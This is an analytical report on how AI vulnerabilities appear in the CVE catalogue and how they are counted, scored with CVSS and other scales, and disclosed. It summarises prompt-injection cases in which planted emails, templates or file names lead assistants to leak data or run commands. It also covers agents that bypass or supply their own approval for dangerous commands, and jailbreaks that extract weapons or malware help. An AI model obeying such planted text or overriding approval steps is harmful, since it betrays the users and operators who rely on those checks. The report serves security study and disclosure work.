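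The record does not make clear what the flaw violated. The scores gave outsiders information about the filter, and the filter might then let malicious mail through. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, counting only the loss of information, which it considered slight. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the flaw under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", which describes neither problem.

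In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that the flaw exists but argues that it seldom matters. Most customers also run a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy made from old scores doesn't match that engine. Proofpoint also updates its spam rules every five minutes. The attack also relies on customers' other mail systems returning undeliverable messages with the scores still attached.

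Proofpoint advised customers to have the product check that a recipient exists before passing a message on, which prevents those returned messages. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers without weakening the filtering. Neither step changes the model, and Proofpoint's severity assessment lists the remedy as temporary.

This record is nearly useless to a vulnerability scanner. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* has "n/a" in the fields for supplier, product and version. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists versions up to 8 September 2019, probably just because the researchers presented the attack at a conference around that date. Proofpoint, the supplier, lists every version as affected, so a build from early 2020 would have appeared safe in INCIBE's data but vulnerable in Proofpoint's. However, an administrator who followed the link to Proofpoint's response would have found two settings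 to change.

These records were so unusual that specialists could miss one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) wrote that, to their knowledge, the NVD had only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model as of September 2022, Proofpoint's. But the Face ID record had been public for nearly three years by then. Jonathan Spring, who led the thought experiment about the shirt, co-wrote the report. The omission is understandable, because the record was filed under iOS and authentication, where a search for AI products wouldn't find it. Only a phrase in the description shows that a model was involved.

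### Applications that trusted a fooled model

With the arrival of language models, suppliers began to get CVE IDs for prompt injection. The table shows eight cases. The 2026 records come from GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of records tagged CWE-1427 in a European vulnerability database.

| CVE ID | Product | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
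| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Extract confidential data | Microsoft's servers |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code | Read a private discussion | 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 |
| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab | Cause commands to run under another user's name | 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-46580 | Eclipse Theia, a framework for code editors | Steal data or run commands, through planted template files | 1.71.0 |
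| CVE-2026-44688 | Eclipse Theia | The same, through file and folder names | 1.71.0 |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for AI agents | Run code without the user's consent | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents | Steal passwords and delete files | No version listed |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, a media library manager | Run commands on the host computer | No version listed |

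The Copilot flaw, which Aim Security discovered and named EchoLeak, is a real example of the kind of flaw that made the email assistant leak an invoice. A stranger's email could cause Copilot to send out confidential data it could access, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft named Copilot in the record rather than the language model behind it, and fixed the flaw on its own servers before publishing the ID in June 2025. There was nothing for customers to install or for scanners to detect. The record still gave people a standard way to refer to the flaw and gave security staff a reason to reconsider how many documents Copilot could read.

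GitLab's records are more practical because many customers run GitLab on their own computers. GitLab's staff found the 2026 flaw themselves, reserved an ID on 23 September and published the record on 13 October, with an instruction to upgrade. A customer doesn't need to understand prompt injection to use this record the way a shop uses the one for its Dahua camera.

The two Theia records show how to test whether flaws are independently fixable when there is application code to examine. Theia automatically loaded certain template files from a project's folder, and a malicious project could use them to replace the assistant's instructions. Theia also put the names of files and folders into the prompt without distinguishing them from instructions. The same researcher found both flaws, they had the same consequences, and version 1.71.0 dealt with both. But the developers could have stopped loading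 the templates without changing how they handled names, so two IDs are correct.

The possible fixes differ in how complete they could be. If the application no longer loads templates from projects the user doesn't trust, no malicious template gets in, however it is worded. That fix would be as complete as the length check in the camera. File names are harder to block because an assistant can hardly work on a project without seeing them. Marking the names as untrusted would be a weak fix on its own, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search nearly always beat Spotlighting, which works that way. Turning off the features that send data out or run commands would be much stronger. Both Theia records list the same fixed version without describing what the developers changed, so a customer can't tell whether they blocked the attack or only made it harder.

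Two of the records concern approval steps that failed. Amazon's toolkit was supposed to ask a person before running code, but a crafted prompt could reach the same function through another tool without triggering the request for approval. In MoviePilot, the model could itself supply the confirmation that a dangerous command required. Both suppliers need to stop the model from bypassing or giving approval, not make it harder to fool, and NVIDIA is right that this control belongs in the application.

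In the Context7 case, a flaw in one product caused damage in another. An attacker could plant instructions in material that Context7 served, and a programmer's coding agent would follow them when it made a routine request for documentation. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the ID, rated the impact as none on Context7 itself and high on connected systems. The agents were arguably also at fault, because they followed instructions from an outside service. Naming Context7 makes sense if a change there protects the users of every agent connected to it, though a different documentation service could put the same agents at risk.

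The Context7 flaw became public on 5 March 2026 but did not get a CVE record until 18 August. For more than five months, anyone who relied on CVE IDs for warnings would not have been alerted to it. According to the record, the supplier's notice was a LinkedIn post.

None of the eight records names a model as the affected product. Theia works with models from several companies, and a file name that fools one model may not fool another, but the record lists every installation before 1.71.0 as vulnerable. This is sensible if application developers should assume any model can be fooled. It also means buyers can't use these records to find out which models are easiest to fool.

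### Counting the records

The largest academic count is by Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study presented at the AISec workshop that October. It covers about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, far too many to read by hand, so a system of several AI agents sorted them. The system used an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. Each record went into one of three categories:

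- Non-AI, for records that have nothing to do with AI.
- AI supply chain, for traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on.
- Adversarial AI, for flaws that involve attacks on the AI itself.

The system then matched the adversarial records to the types of attack in a taxonomy that NIST published in 2025.

About 1.57 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were supply-chain flaws (1.05 per cent of all records). The adversarial category made up 0.52 per cent of all records, or about 670, and disclosures in this category increased from 2024.

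Even 670 is far more than the one record that Musser and colleagues knew of. Much of the difference must come from the later period and the broader definition, since a prompt injection flaw in an application can count as adversarial AI without being a flaw in a model. The count is also sensitive to classification errors. If the system had wrongly put one in 200 of the roughly 126,000 non-AI records into the adversarial category, that would have produced about 630 records, so a classifier that is right more than 99 per cent of the time can still give a poor estimate of something this rare. The finding that conventional flaws outnumber adversarial ones is more reliable than the exact count.

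Maugeri also found that some kinds of attack in NIST's taxonomy were underrepresented in the records, and recommended writing more detailed descriptions and using the full advisories and other external references linked from the records. For example, CVE-2026-70331, a record for Microsoft's Edge browser on iPhones, is described only as improper neutralisation of input to a language model that lets an attacker "perform spoofing over a network". Users can update to the listed version, but neither a person nor a classifier could work out from that description what the model did wrong.

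Researchers who read the advisories individually have found a similar mix of flaws. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's security advisories for terms related to language models and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026. The most common flaws were familiar types, such as code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of data. The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

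This result partly reflects the choice of source, because GitHub's advisories cover software packages and were unlikely to include a weakness in a model's weights. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories for packages unrelated to language models.

Shifat and colleagues then labelled 100 of the relevant advisories using a different scheme, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which describes how a system becomes exposed rather than which coding mistake it contains. Two people labelled each advisory independently and mostly agreed. Supply-chain risk applied to 44 per cent of the advisories, excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom or too many permissions) to 20 per cent, and prompt injection to 18 per cent. More than a third had several labels.

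One of their examples is a flaw in spacy-llm, a library for using language models to process text. The advisory correctly classifies the flaw as code injection, but the classification doesn't show that an attacker exploits it through prompt templates and text that the model generates. GitHub's advisories have no field for language model involvement, so the researchers had to examine all 133 affected packages by hand to find out which ones used such models.

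*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws in which the language model plays a part in the attack from other flaws in software for language models, a distinction the existing fields don't allow. Four types of injection flaw account for 65.9 per cent of the flaws with a model in the loop, a much higher concentration than among the other flaws. Flaws with a model in the loop also had, on average, 28.8 per cent more critical ratings than the others. This fits with what Shifat and colleagues found. The types of coding mistake are already known, but the presence of a model affects which ones occur and how serious they are.

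Security companies have published their own totals, which depend almost entirely on what each company chose to count. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* quotes Trend Micro's count of all AI-related CVE IDs. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers the CVE IDs of 50 AI vendors. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and leaves out secondary tools such as website plugins with AI features.

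| Count | Period | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, all AI-related | 2025 | More than 2,100 |
| Expel, 50 AI vendors | Up to publication | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri, all AI-relevant | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| Maugeri, adversarial AI | 2021–2025 | About 670 |
| Fluency Security, frameworks and implementations | 2024 | 4 |
| Fluency Security, frameworks and implementations | Part of 2025 | 13 |
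| GCVE, records tagged CWE-1427 | Up to October 2026 | 19 |

Trend Micro's total for 2025 alone is higher than Maugeri's for five years, while Fluency Security's for part of 2025 is less than a hundredth of Trend Micro's. These counts differ so much that someone could quote them to argue either that the catalogue contains a great many AI flaws or that it contains hardly any. None of them measures how many deployed models an attacker can fool. Expel reported evidence of exploitation for only 4.2 per cent of the flaws it tracked.

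### Why the catalogue shows so little model behaviour

Nineteen records is very few for a tag that covers prompt injection, given how often researchers demonstrate such attacks. The number is low partly because CNAs use the tag unevenly and leave it off records that seem to deserve it. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of security auditing for AI agents, lists CVE IDs for agents misled by code comments, project documentation and replies from outside tools. Three of these, CVE-2026-81833 to CVE-2026-81835, were not among the 19, either because nobody tagged them or because they appeared too late. *AgentLens* describes the three as code injection, and a CNA might reasonably have filed them that way.

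The prompt injection tag, CWE-1427, also appears on flaws where it doesn't really belong. MCP Calculate Server is a small program that does arithmetic for AI agents. Before version 0.1.1, it passed mathematical expressions to a function that would run any code they contained. The record for this flaw, CVE-2026-44717, has "Prompt Injection" in its title and lists CWE-1427 alongside the tag for code injection. Yet anyone who could send the program an expression could exploit the flaw without manipulating a model, and the fix is the same as for any program that runs untrusted input as code.

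Better tagging would have a limited effect on the count, because many flaws never get a record to tag. EchoLeak has one because Microsoft chose to assign an identifier to a flaw that required no action from customers. OpenAI's policy would generally exclude a similar leak from its own servers, as well as any jailbreak. Such exclusions are common. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that their disclosure policies excluded issues with AI features more often than any other kind of issue. Only 64 per cent of the vendors had a channel for reporting flaws.

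New kinds of product have also had little time to collect records. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) examined applications built on System One models, a class of AI model first available on 15 September 2026. By late November, the researchers had identified dozens of weaknesses, including 40 cases where an application did not properly check the model's responses. A search of the CVE database found no relevant records. The researchers suggest that formal disclosure may not have caught up yet.

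Even when a prompt injection flaw has a CVE ID, the supplier may deny that the flaw is its own. CVE-2025-46059 concerns LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. According to the record, a crafted email could lead an application that used LangChain's Gmail tools to run an attacker's code. The supplier disputes this, and the record includes its argument that the danger came from code a user had written without following LangChain's security advice. The dispute is about who should have prevented the model from running code after reading the email, not whether an email can mislead it. Under the CVE Program's counting rules, the answer depends on whether LangChain offered a secure way to use those tools.

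## Scoring the severity of a model flaw

Most CVE records come with a CVSS score, and for years many organisations patched in order of that score. The formula gives odd results for models. Gradient descent scores the maximum of 10.0. A website chatbot that a user persuaded to go off topic scores 7.5 or 8.7, depending on the CVSS version. Dahua gave a similar score, 8.1, to a flaw that lets strangers take over a camera.

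### The formula

In CVSS version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether the attacker can work over a network or has to be closer, whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The fifth, called scope, is whether the damage can spread from the vulnerable component to other systems. For the last three, the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high. The string of eight answers is called a vector.

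Each answer has a fixed weight, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them like this:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Combined loss L = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × L
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵

The scorer adds exploitability and impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope is changed, caps the result at 10, and rounds up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is.

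The weights are 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, and 0.85 each for needing no privileges and no user interaction. These conditions are the best for an attacker and give the maximum exploitability, about 3.89. A high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0.

The answers depend on where people use the product, so under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, scorers should assume the "reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". For the Dahua flaw, that is a camera anyone on the internet can reach. Owners of better-protected cameras can lower their own score with additional "environmental" metrics.

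### Why gradient descent gets the maximum

Spring and colleagues tried the formula on VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. They thought an attacker could plausibly work remotely, automate the attack, and need no account or help from anyone, so they gave the worst answer to all four exploitability questions. They marked the scope as changed because fooling a model can change the behaviour of the car or robot around it. They set integrity to high because a forced misclassification is an integrity failure, and availability to high because a Tesla that changes lanes at an attacker's command could crash. They left confidentiality at none.

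The combined loss is then 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 0.806, and the impact is about 5.76. Adding 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.0.

Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other flaws. They suspected CVSS was at fault, since people had already complained that it is a poor fit for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots.

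The word "reasonable" causes the trouble, because a camera has a limited range of sensible uses but people use gradient descent for nearly everything. The worst case is a maximum over all those uses, so a new use can raise the score but never lower it. Once somebody puts a neural network in a car, the flaw also scores 10.0 for a museum that sorts photographs with one. If the museum let registered volunteers upload pictures, and the worst outcome were a misfiled picture, the same formula would give 4.3 for the museum's use alone.

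The vector for VU#425163 may not describe any single system. It combines the ease of attacking an online service with the damage from attacking a car. The Tesla attack used stickers on the road, which don't fit well into any CVSS category for access. If a scorer treated them as physical access (a weight of 0.2), the car's own score would be 7.3.

Every other serious attack on neural networks would get the highest score in the same way, so the scores couldn't help anyone decide which to deal with first. A particular model object is easier to score if it is used for one task, such as detecting people. A general-purpose language model is nearly as hard to score as an algorithm, because its uses range from homework help to managing servers.

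### Two scores for one chatbot

Millie, a website chatbot from 1millionbot, relies on OpenAI's services. David Utón Amaya found that he could get it to answer questions outside its permitted subjects. He worded a question so that when the model answered "true", it also carried out an instruction inside the question. INCIBE coordinated the disclosure and assigned CVE-2026-4399 to the flaw.

INCIBE scored it at 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. The vector in the CVE record, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), describes an easy network attack with a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss. NVD's analysts disagreed two weeks later. Their CVSS 3.1 vector, which CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) reproduces, has a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality at all. (The change history in Arawa's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) has the new vector arriving on 13 April,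 within a minute of NVD's update.)

The combined loss is 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives 7.48, which rounds up to NVD's score of 7.5.

The whole gap between 8.7 and 7.5 comes from version 4.0, which replaced version 3.1's equations with a table based on experts' rankings of groups of similar vectors. Version 3.1 gives confidentiality and integrity the same weights, so NVD would still have arrived at 7.5 if it had agreed with INCIBE about what the attacker gained. INCIBE would also have arrived at 8.7 with NVD's answers. The scores alone therefore don't show that the two organisations had opposite views of the harm.

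According to the record, an attacker could obtain "prohibited information", use the service for other purposes, and run extra work on 1millionbot's computers or its OpenAI account. "Prohibited" could mean secret or just off-topic, and neither the record nor the notice mentions a confidential document or leaked personal data. That makes INCIBE's high loss of confidentiality hard to justify. NVD's choice fits better because the attacker did change how the chatbot behaved, though apparently only in the attacker's own conversation. With a low loss of integrity, the score would be 5.3. The clearest victim is 1millionbot, which pays for the extra use, but CVSS has no metric for theft of service.

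The same researcher found a second flaw in Millie, CVE-2026-4400. According to INCIBE's notice, anyone who had the ID of another user's conversation could read it without logging in. This is a plain breach of privacy, yet INCIBE scored it at 7.0, well below its score for the off-topic answers. The score is lower partly because an attacker needs the ID. Still, a customer who fixed the flaws in order of score would have stopped the off-topic answers first and left other people's conversations exposed in the meantime.

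The CVE record also lists the wrong affected version. It marks 3.6.0 as affected and every other version as unaffected by default, although its "solution" field gives 3.6.0 as the version that fixes both flaws. INCIBE's notice correctly lists versions before 3.6.0 as affected. A scanner that followed the record would have warned customers who had installed the fix but not those who still needed it. NVD's analysis corrected this, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026), the entry in its database, now excludes 3.6.0. But the entry also now classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-77), so someone looking for prompt injection could miss it.

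### What CVSS has no place for

Attacks on models often work only some of the time, and CVSS can hardly express that. In version 3.1, the nearest metric is attack complexity, which is either low or high. Low means an attacker can expect repeatable success. A jailbreak that works once in 30 attempts doesn't meet that definition, unless the attack is taken to include a script that retries it all night. A scorer could defend either value, and choosing high instead of low would reduce the Millie flaw's score from 7.5 to 5.9. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for attacks that may need several launches, but it also has only two values, so it doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that takes three attempts from one that takes three thousand.

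A score also covers only one product and doesn't reflect how widely a flaw reaches. If the wording that fooled Millie worked on every chatbot built on the same OpenAI model, the score would still be 7.5. Scores for ordinary software work the same way, so a flaw in an obscure program can outscore one in Windows. However, jailbreaks quite often work on competitors' products, which attacks on ordinary software seldom do.

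Harm to outsiders is the most serious omission. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a dangerous pathogen scores zero if the scorer decides that the developer's own systems lost nothing. If the scorer counts the model's refusals as part of its integrity, the same jailbreak scores 7.5, as Millie did for discussing topics it shouldn't have. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification includes a supplemental metric for human safety, but supplemental metrics don't alter the score, and INCIBE left this one undefined for Millie.

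CVSS works better for reflecting the authority an application gives its model when the flaw belongs to the application. Whoever scored the Copilot flaw knew that Copilot could read a company's documents. Someone scoring a flaw in the model alone has to assume some level of access, and scoring for the "reasonable worst case" pushes them towards the most powerful application built on it. Organisations could use the environmental metrics to correct for this in each deployment, but Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* expects that most won't, because they didn't for ordinary flaws.

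### Millie on four other scales

There are several alternatives to CVSS. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces the score with a decision tree. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Microsoft announced a severity classification for its own AI products in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in 2026. The Millie flaw gets very different results under each. CISA supplied the SSVC answers for it, and the Microsoft and Anthropic results below come from applying each company's published criteria.

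| Method | Result for CVE-2026-4399 |
|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 (INCIBE) | 8.7, high |
| CVSS 3.1 (NVD) | 7.5, high |
| SSVC, CISA's tree | "Track" for most organisations, "Attend" if the chatbot is essential |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Starts from 8.7, then adjusts for what the AI can do |
| Microsoft's classification | Content issue, with no security severity |
| Anthropic's draft scale | CJS-0, informational |

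Spring and colleagues favoured SSVC, which Spring helped to design. In CISA's version, the result depends partly on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. For Millie, CISA recorded no exploitation, an automatable attack, and partial control. The organisation then rates how much its mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. For Millie, a "low" or "medium" rating leads to "Track", meaning the organisation can fix the flaw in its normal round of updates, while a "high" rating leads to "Attend", meaning it should fix the flaw sooner.

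This avoids the worst-case problem, because the museum and the carmaker answer the last question for themselves. A forecast of attacks also supports "Track". NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026), from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, lists a score of 0.00224 (about one in 450) from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days.

CISA's (2026) June directive on ranking patches keeps three of the SSVC questions, but Securin points out that it replaces the one about the organisation's mission with a simpler one about whether the system is reachable from the internet. Agencies can put off low-risk fixes, in some cases until the next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. SSVC has its own weakness for models, because its results rate how urgently a fix should be applied. When a flaw rated urgent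 has no fix, the owner must choose between a mitigation and switching the model off.

OWASP built AIVSS for agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by using tools. As Spektion describes version 0.8, the scorer combines the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the agent's powers, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for any mitigations. If Millie can only answer questions, the agent score should add little. The same flaw in an assistant that can send email and read invoices should score higher.

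But AIVSS has to start from a CVSS score someone has already assigned, so INCIBE's doubtful 8.7 carries over. OWASP's document also includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. Ratings such as "low" and "high" rank flaws without establishing how far apart they are, so arithmetic on them, in CVSS as well as AIVSS, gives a number that looks more exact than it is.

Microsoft grades prompt injection by what the attacker gets. The flaw is critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or act with another user's privileges without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click, it is "important", one grade lower. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, it is a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. The invoice leak from the email assistant would be critical. Millie's off-topic answers would get no security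 rating, which seems right, since nobody has shown that another user lost anything.

Microsoft applies the same three levels to adversarial examples. If a thief wears a shirt that makes a detector report an empty shop, the attack would count as a "content issue" because it has only influenced the model's output, even though it enables a burglary. The classification works well when the harm involves data or privileges, but poorly when a wrong answer is itself the harm.

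Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each intended to be several times more serious than the last. The scorer adds up marks on four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the first mark is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to the flaw behind Millie's answers. Even if it did, the flaw would be rated CJS-0, because anyone can query the same model through their own account.

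The first axis makes the level depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found it, that would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be CJS-0. A CVSS base score, by contrast, is supposed to stay constant over time.

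The draft also fills some of the gaps in CVSS. A jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries gets a lower mark than one that works at once. The sum of the marks is a minimum, which scorers may raise but not lower, for example if the developer has no prospect of mitigating the jailbreak. The scale doesn't count how many companies' models a jailbreak defeats, but *Jailbreak Evaluation* does. It comes from 0DIN, a company that pays people for reporting jailbreaks. Breadth across vendors and models makes up 40 per cent of its score, so a jailbreak with full marks for everything else and none for breadth would score only 6 out of 10.

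Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, objects that Anthropic's criteria leave out what the jailbroken model can reach and do. A customer-service chatbot and a model that controls a company's servers could get the same level for the same jailbreak. Anthropic might reply that it is rating the help a jailbreak gives an attacker, who uses the model's answer elsewhere. That is a fair account of a jailbreak, but it makes the scale unsuitable for prompt injection, where the attacker does damage through the model's own access.

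### Whether raters agree

There is little evidence that people who score the same model flaw independently reach the same result. NIST (2022) found that scores from the CVSS 3 equation match the judgement of the experts who maintain it quite closely, which supports the way the equation converts a vector into a number. The disagreement over Millie arose at the earlier step, when INCIBE and NVD turned the same description into different vectors. NCSC-NL's page lists a third score, 4.7 on the centre's own scale, but it partly derives from the CVSS scores and so isn't independent.

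Microsoft and Anthropic explain how to apply their severity scales, but neither reports a trial in which several people rated the same flaws. The two people who labelled advisories for Shifat and colleagues mostly agreed, but they were sorting flaws by type, which is easier than judging how severe they are.

The jailbreak that led Anthropic to publish its scale shows how hard it can be to agree on severity. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon and other companies got Anthropic's model Fable 5 to produce information that was apparently useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described its severity as still contested two weeks after the ban.

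With a shared scale, the two sides would have argued about the same questions, though they might still have disagreed on the answers. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could reproduce what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. On Anthropic's scale, that would make the capability gain small or zero, and the level low. An official who doubted those tests, or who worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock, could score the capability gain much higher. Microsoft's raters probably agree more often, because it is easier to establish whether a stranger obtained another user's data than how much a model's answer would help an expert.

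## Reporting and disclosing a flaw that has no patch

Bitdefender kept the details of the Dahua camera flaw private for four months while Dahua wrote and released a patch, so owners could already protect themselves when the details came out. Coordinated disclosure works if the finder knows which supplier to tell, the supplier can produce a fix, and there is a date after which publication will help more people than it hurts. For flaws in models, at least one of these conditions usually doesn't hold.

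A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers has an obvious supplier, who can change it for every user overnight. But nobody outside the company can inspect the new version, so it is hard to tell whether the change fixed the flaw. The finder can only try the attack again, and if it fails, the supplier may have blocked only that wording. Cattell and Ghosh observe in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a later version may also bring the flaw back. A finder who promised to stay silent until the supplier fixed the flaw may therefore never know when they are free to disclose it.

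The disclosure date is hard to choose when a model's weights are downloadable, because the developer can release a retrained file but can't recall the copies people already have. People running an old detector in a camera are mostly potential victims, such as shops, and will want the new file once they hear about the shirt. The people running an old language model may include attackers, who will want to keep it because it gives them forbidden answers.

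If an attack works on many suppliers' models, the finder has to tell all of them, and they won't all respond at the same speed. The first supplier to announce a fix may reveal the attack while it still works on other suppliers' models.

### Two customs collide

Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machine-learning researchers worked under a "zero notification paradigm", in which someone who found an attack usually published it without warning the people who developed or used the algorithm. A few security researchers do this with ordinary software too, but most tell the supplier first. They imagined a researcher posting an attack on a widely used product and the flaw getting a CVE ID overnight, before the supplier had heard of it. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the two customs would clash, but declined to predict which would prevail.

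Researchers had some reason for their custom. Someone who finds a new way to fool networks trained by gradient descent has no supplier to warn, and the general problem has been public for years. Academics are also under pressure to publish quickly, and Spring and colleagues doubted that they would wait. They also worried that researchers might see a CVE ID as damaging to their reputation and stop sharing trained models. They cited OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months as a sign that the field could learn to coordinate, although OpenAI had delayed a model rather than the news of an attack.

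Practice has changed since then, most clearly among government testers. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, now look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems by arrangement with the companies. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Most camera makers take longer, but this attack combined the hijacking of an agent with traditional software flaws, which programmers know how to repair. AISI also found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by changing its products,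 its enforcement and the training of its filters.

Independent researchers have had a harder time. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes how Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack that used a single invisible character. The researchers got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time. The paper also found that only 18 per cent of 264 AI vendors mentioned AI security in their disclosure documents.

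Many jailbreaks still appear first on social media. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, attribute this partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers have trouble finding. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had such channels. Some researchers may therefore publish without notifying the developer because they can't find where to send a report, rather than because they prefer to.

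### One jailbreak, one supplier

CERT/CC has twice put jailbreaks through the process it uses for ordinary software, with mixed results.

In the earlier case, the researcher Dave Kuszmar found a way to make ChatGPT-4o give instructions that its safeguards should have blocked, for example on making weapons or drugs. OpenAI received notice on 16 December 2024, and CERT/CC published its note, VU#733789, 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

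CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's message for violating its usage policies, but then answered it. One safeguard had evidently detected the violation without preventing the answer, so at least part of the flaw may have been in how the service's components worked together. A flaw of that kind is more like an ordinary bug than a weakness in the model's weights.

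According to the note, OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability". An OpenAI spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for the disclosure and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. The spokesperson did not explain in the statement what OpenAI had changed, when, or whether a variant of the jailbreak would still work. In the note's section for suppliers, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement from the company.

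The note lists no CVE ID, although CERT/CC calls the jailbreak a vulnerability throughout. Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules had removed the restriction on hosted services the previous August, so that was no longer an obstacle. CERT/CC gives no reason for the omission.

### Two jailbreaks, many suppliers

The second note, VU#667211, covers two jailbreaks, one from Kuszmar and one from Jacob Liddle. Each let users get illicit content, including help with weapons, phishing emails and malware, from many companies' chatbots, with almost exactly the same text for each chatbot. CERT/CC lists eight services affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak and seven by Liddle's. It considered each jailbreak low severity on its own but thought their reach across many services made serious misuse more likely.

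Suppliers got different amounts of warning before publication on 25 April 2025. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI received notice on 6 March, 50 days ahead. Meta received notice on 18 March, 38 days ahead, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April, 17 days ahead. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but CERT/CC does not list Microsoft as notified.

DeepSeek is the only supplier with a statement in the note. The example sent to DeepSeek had apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack", not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's security.

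CERT/CC's entry for DeepSeek lists "Not Affected" for one of the two jailbreaks and "Unknown" for the other, even though the note names DeepSeek among the services on which both work. DeepSeek had denied only that the jailbreak was the kind of vulnerability the report described, not that it worked. A customer who checked only the status field would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's chatbot resisted the attack.

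The remaining six suppliers are listed as "Unknown", with no statement. Yet according to the note's "Solution" section, various suppliers provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Perhaps some replied privately. A reader can't tell which chatbots changed, so the note is a useful warning about the attacks but little help in choosing a safer service.

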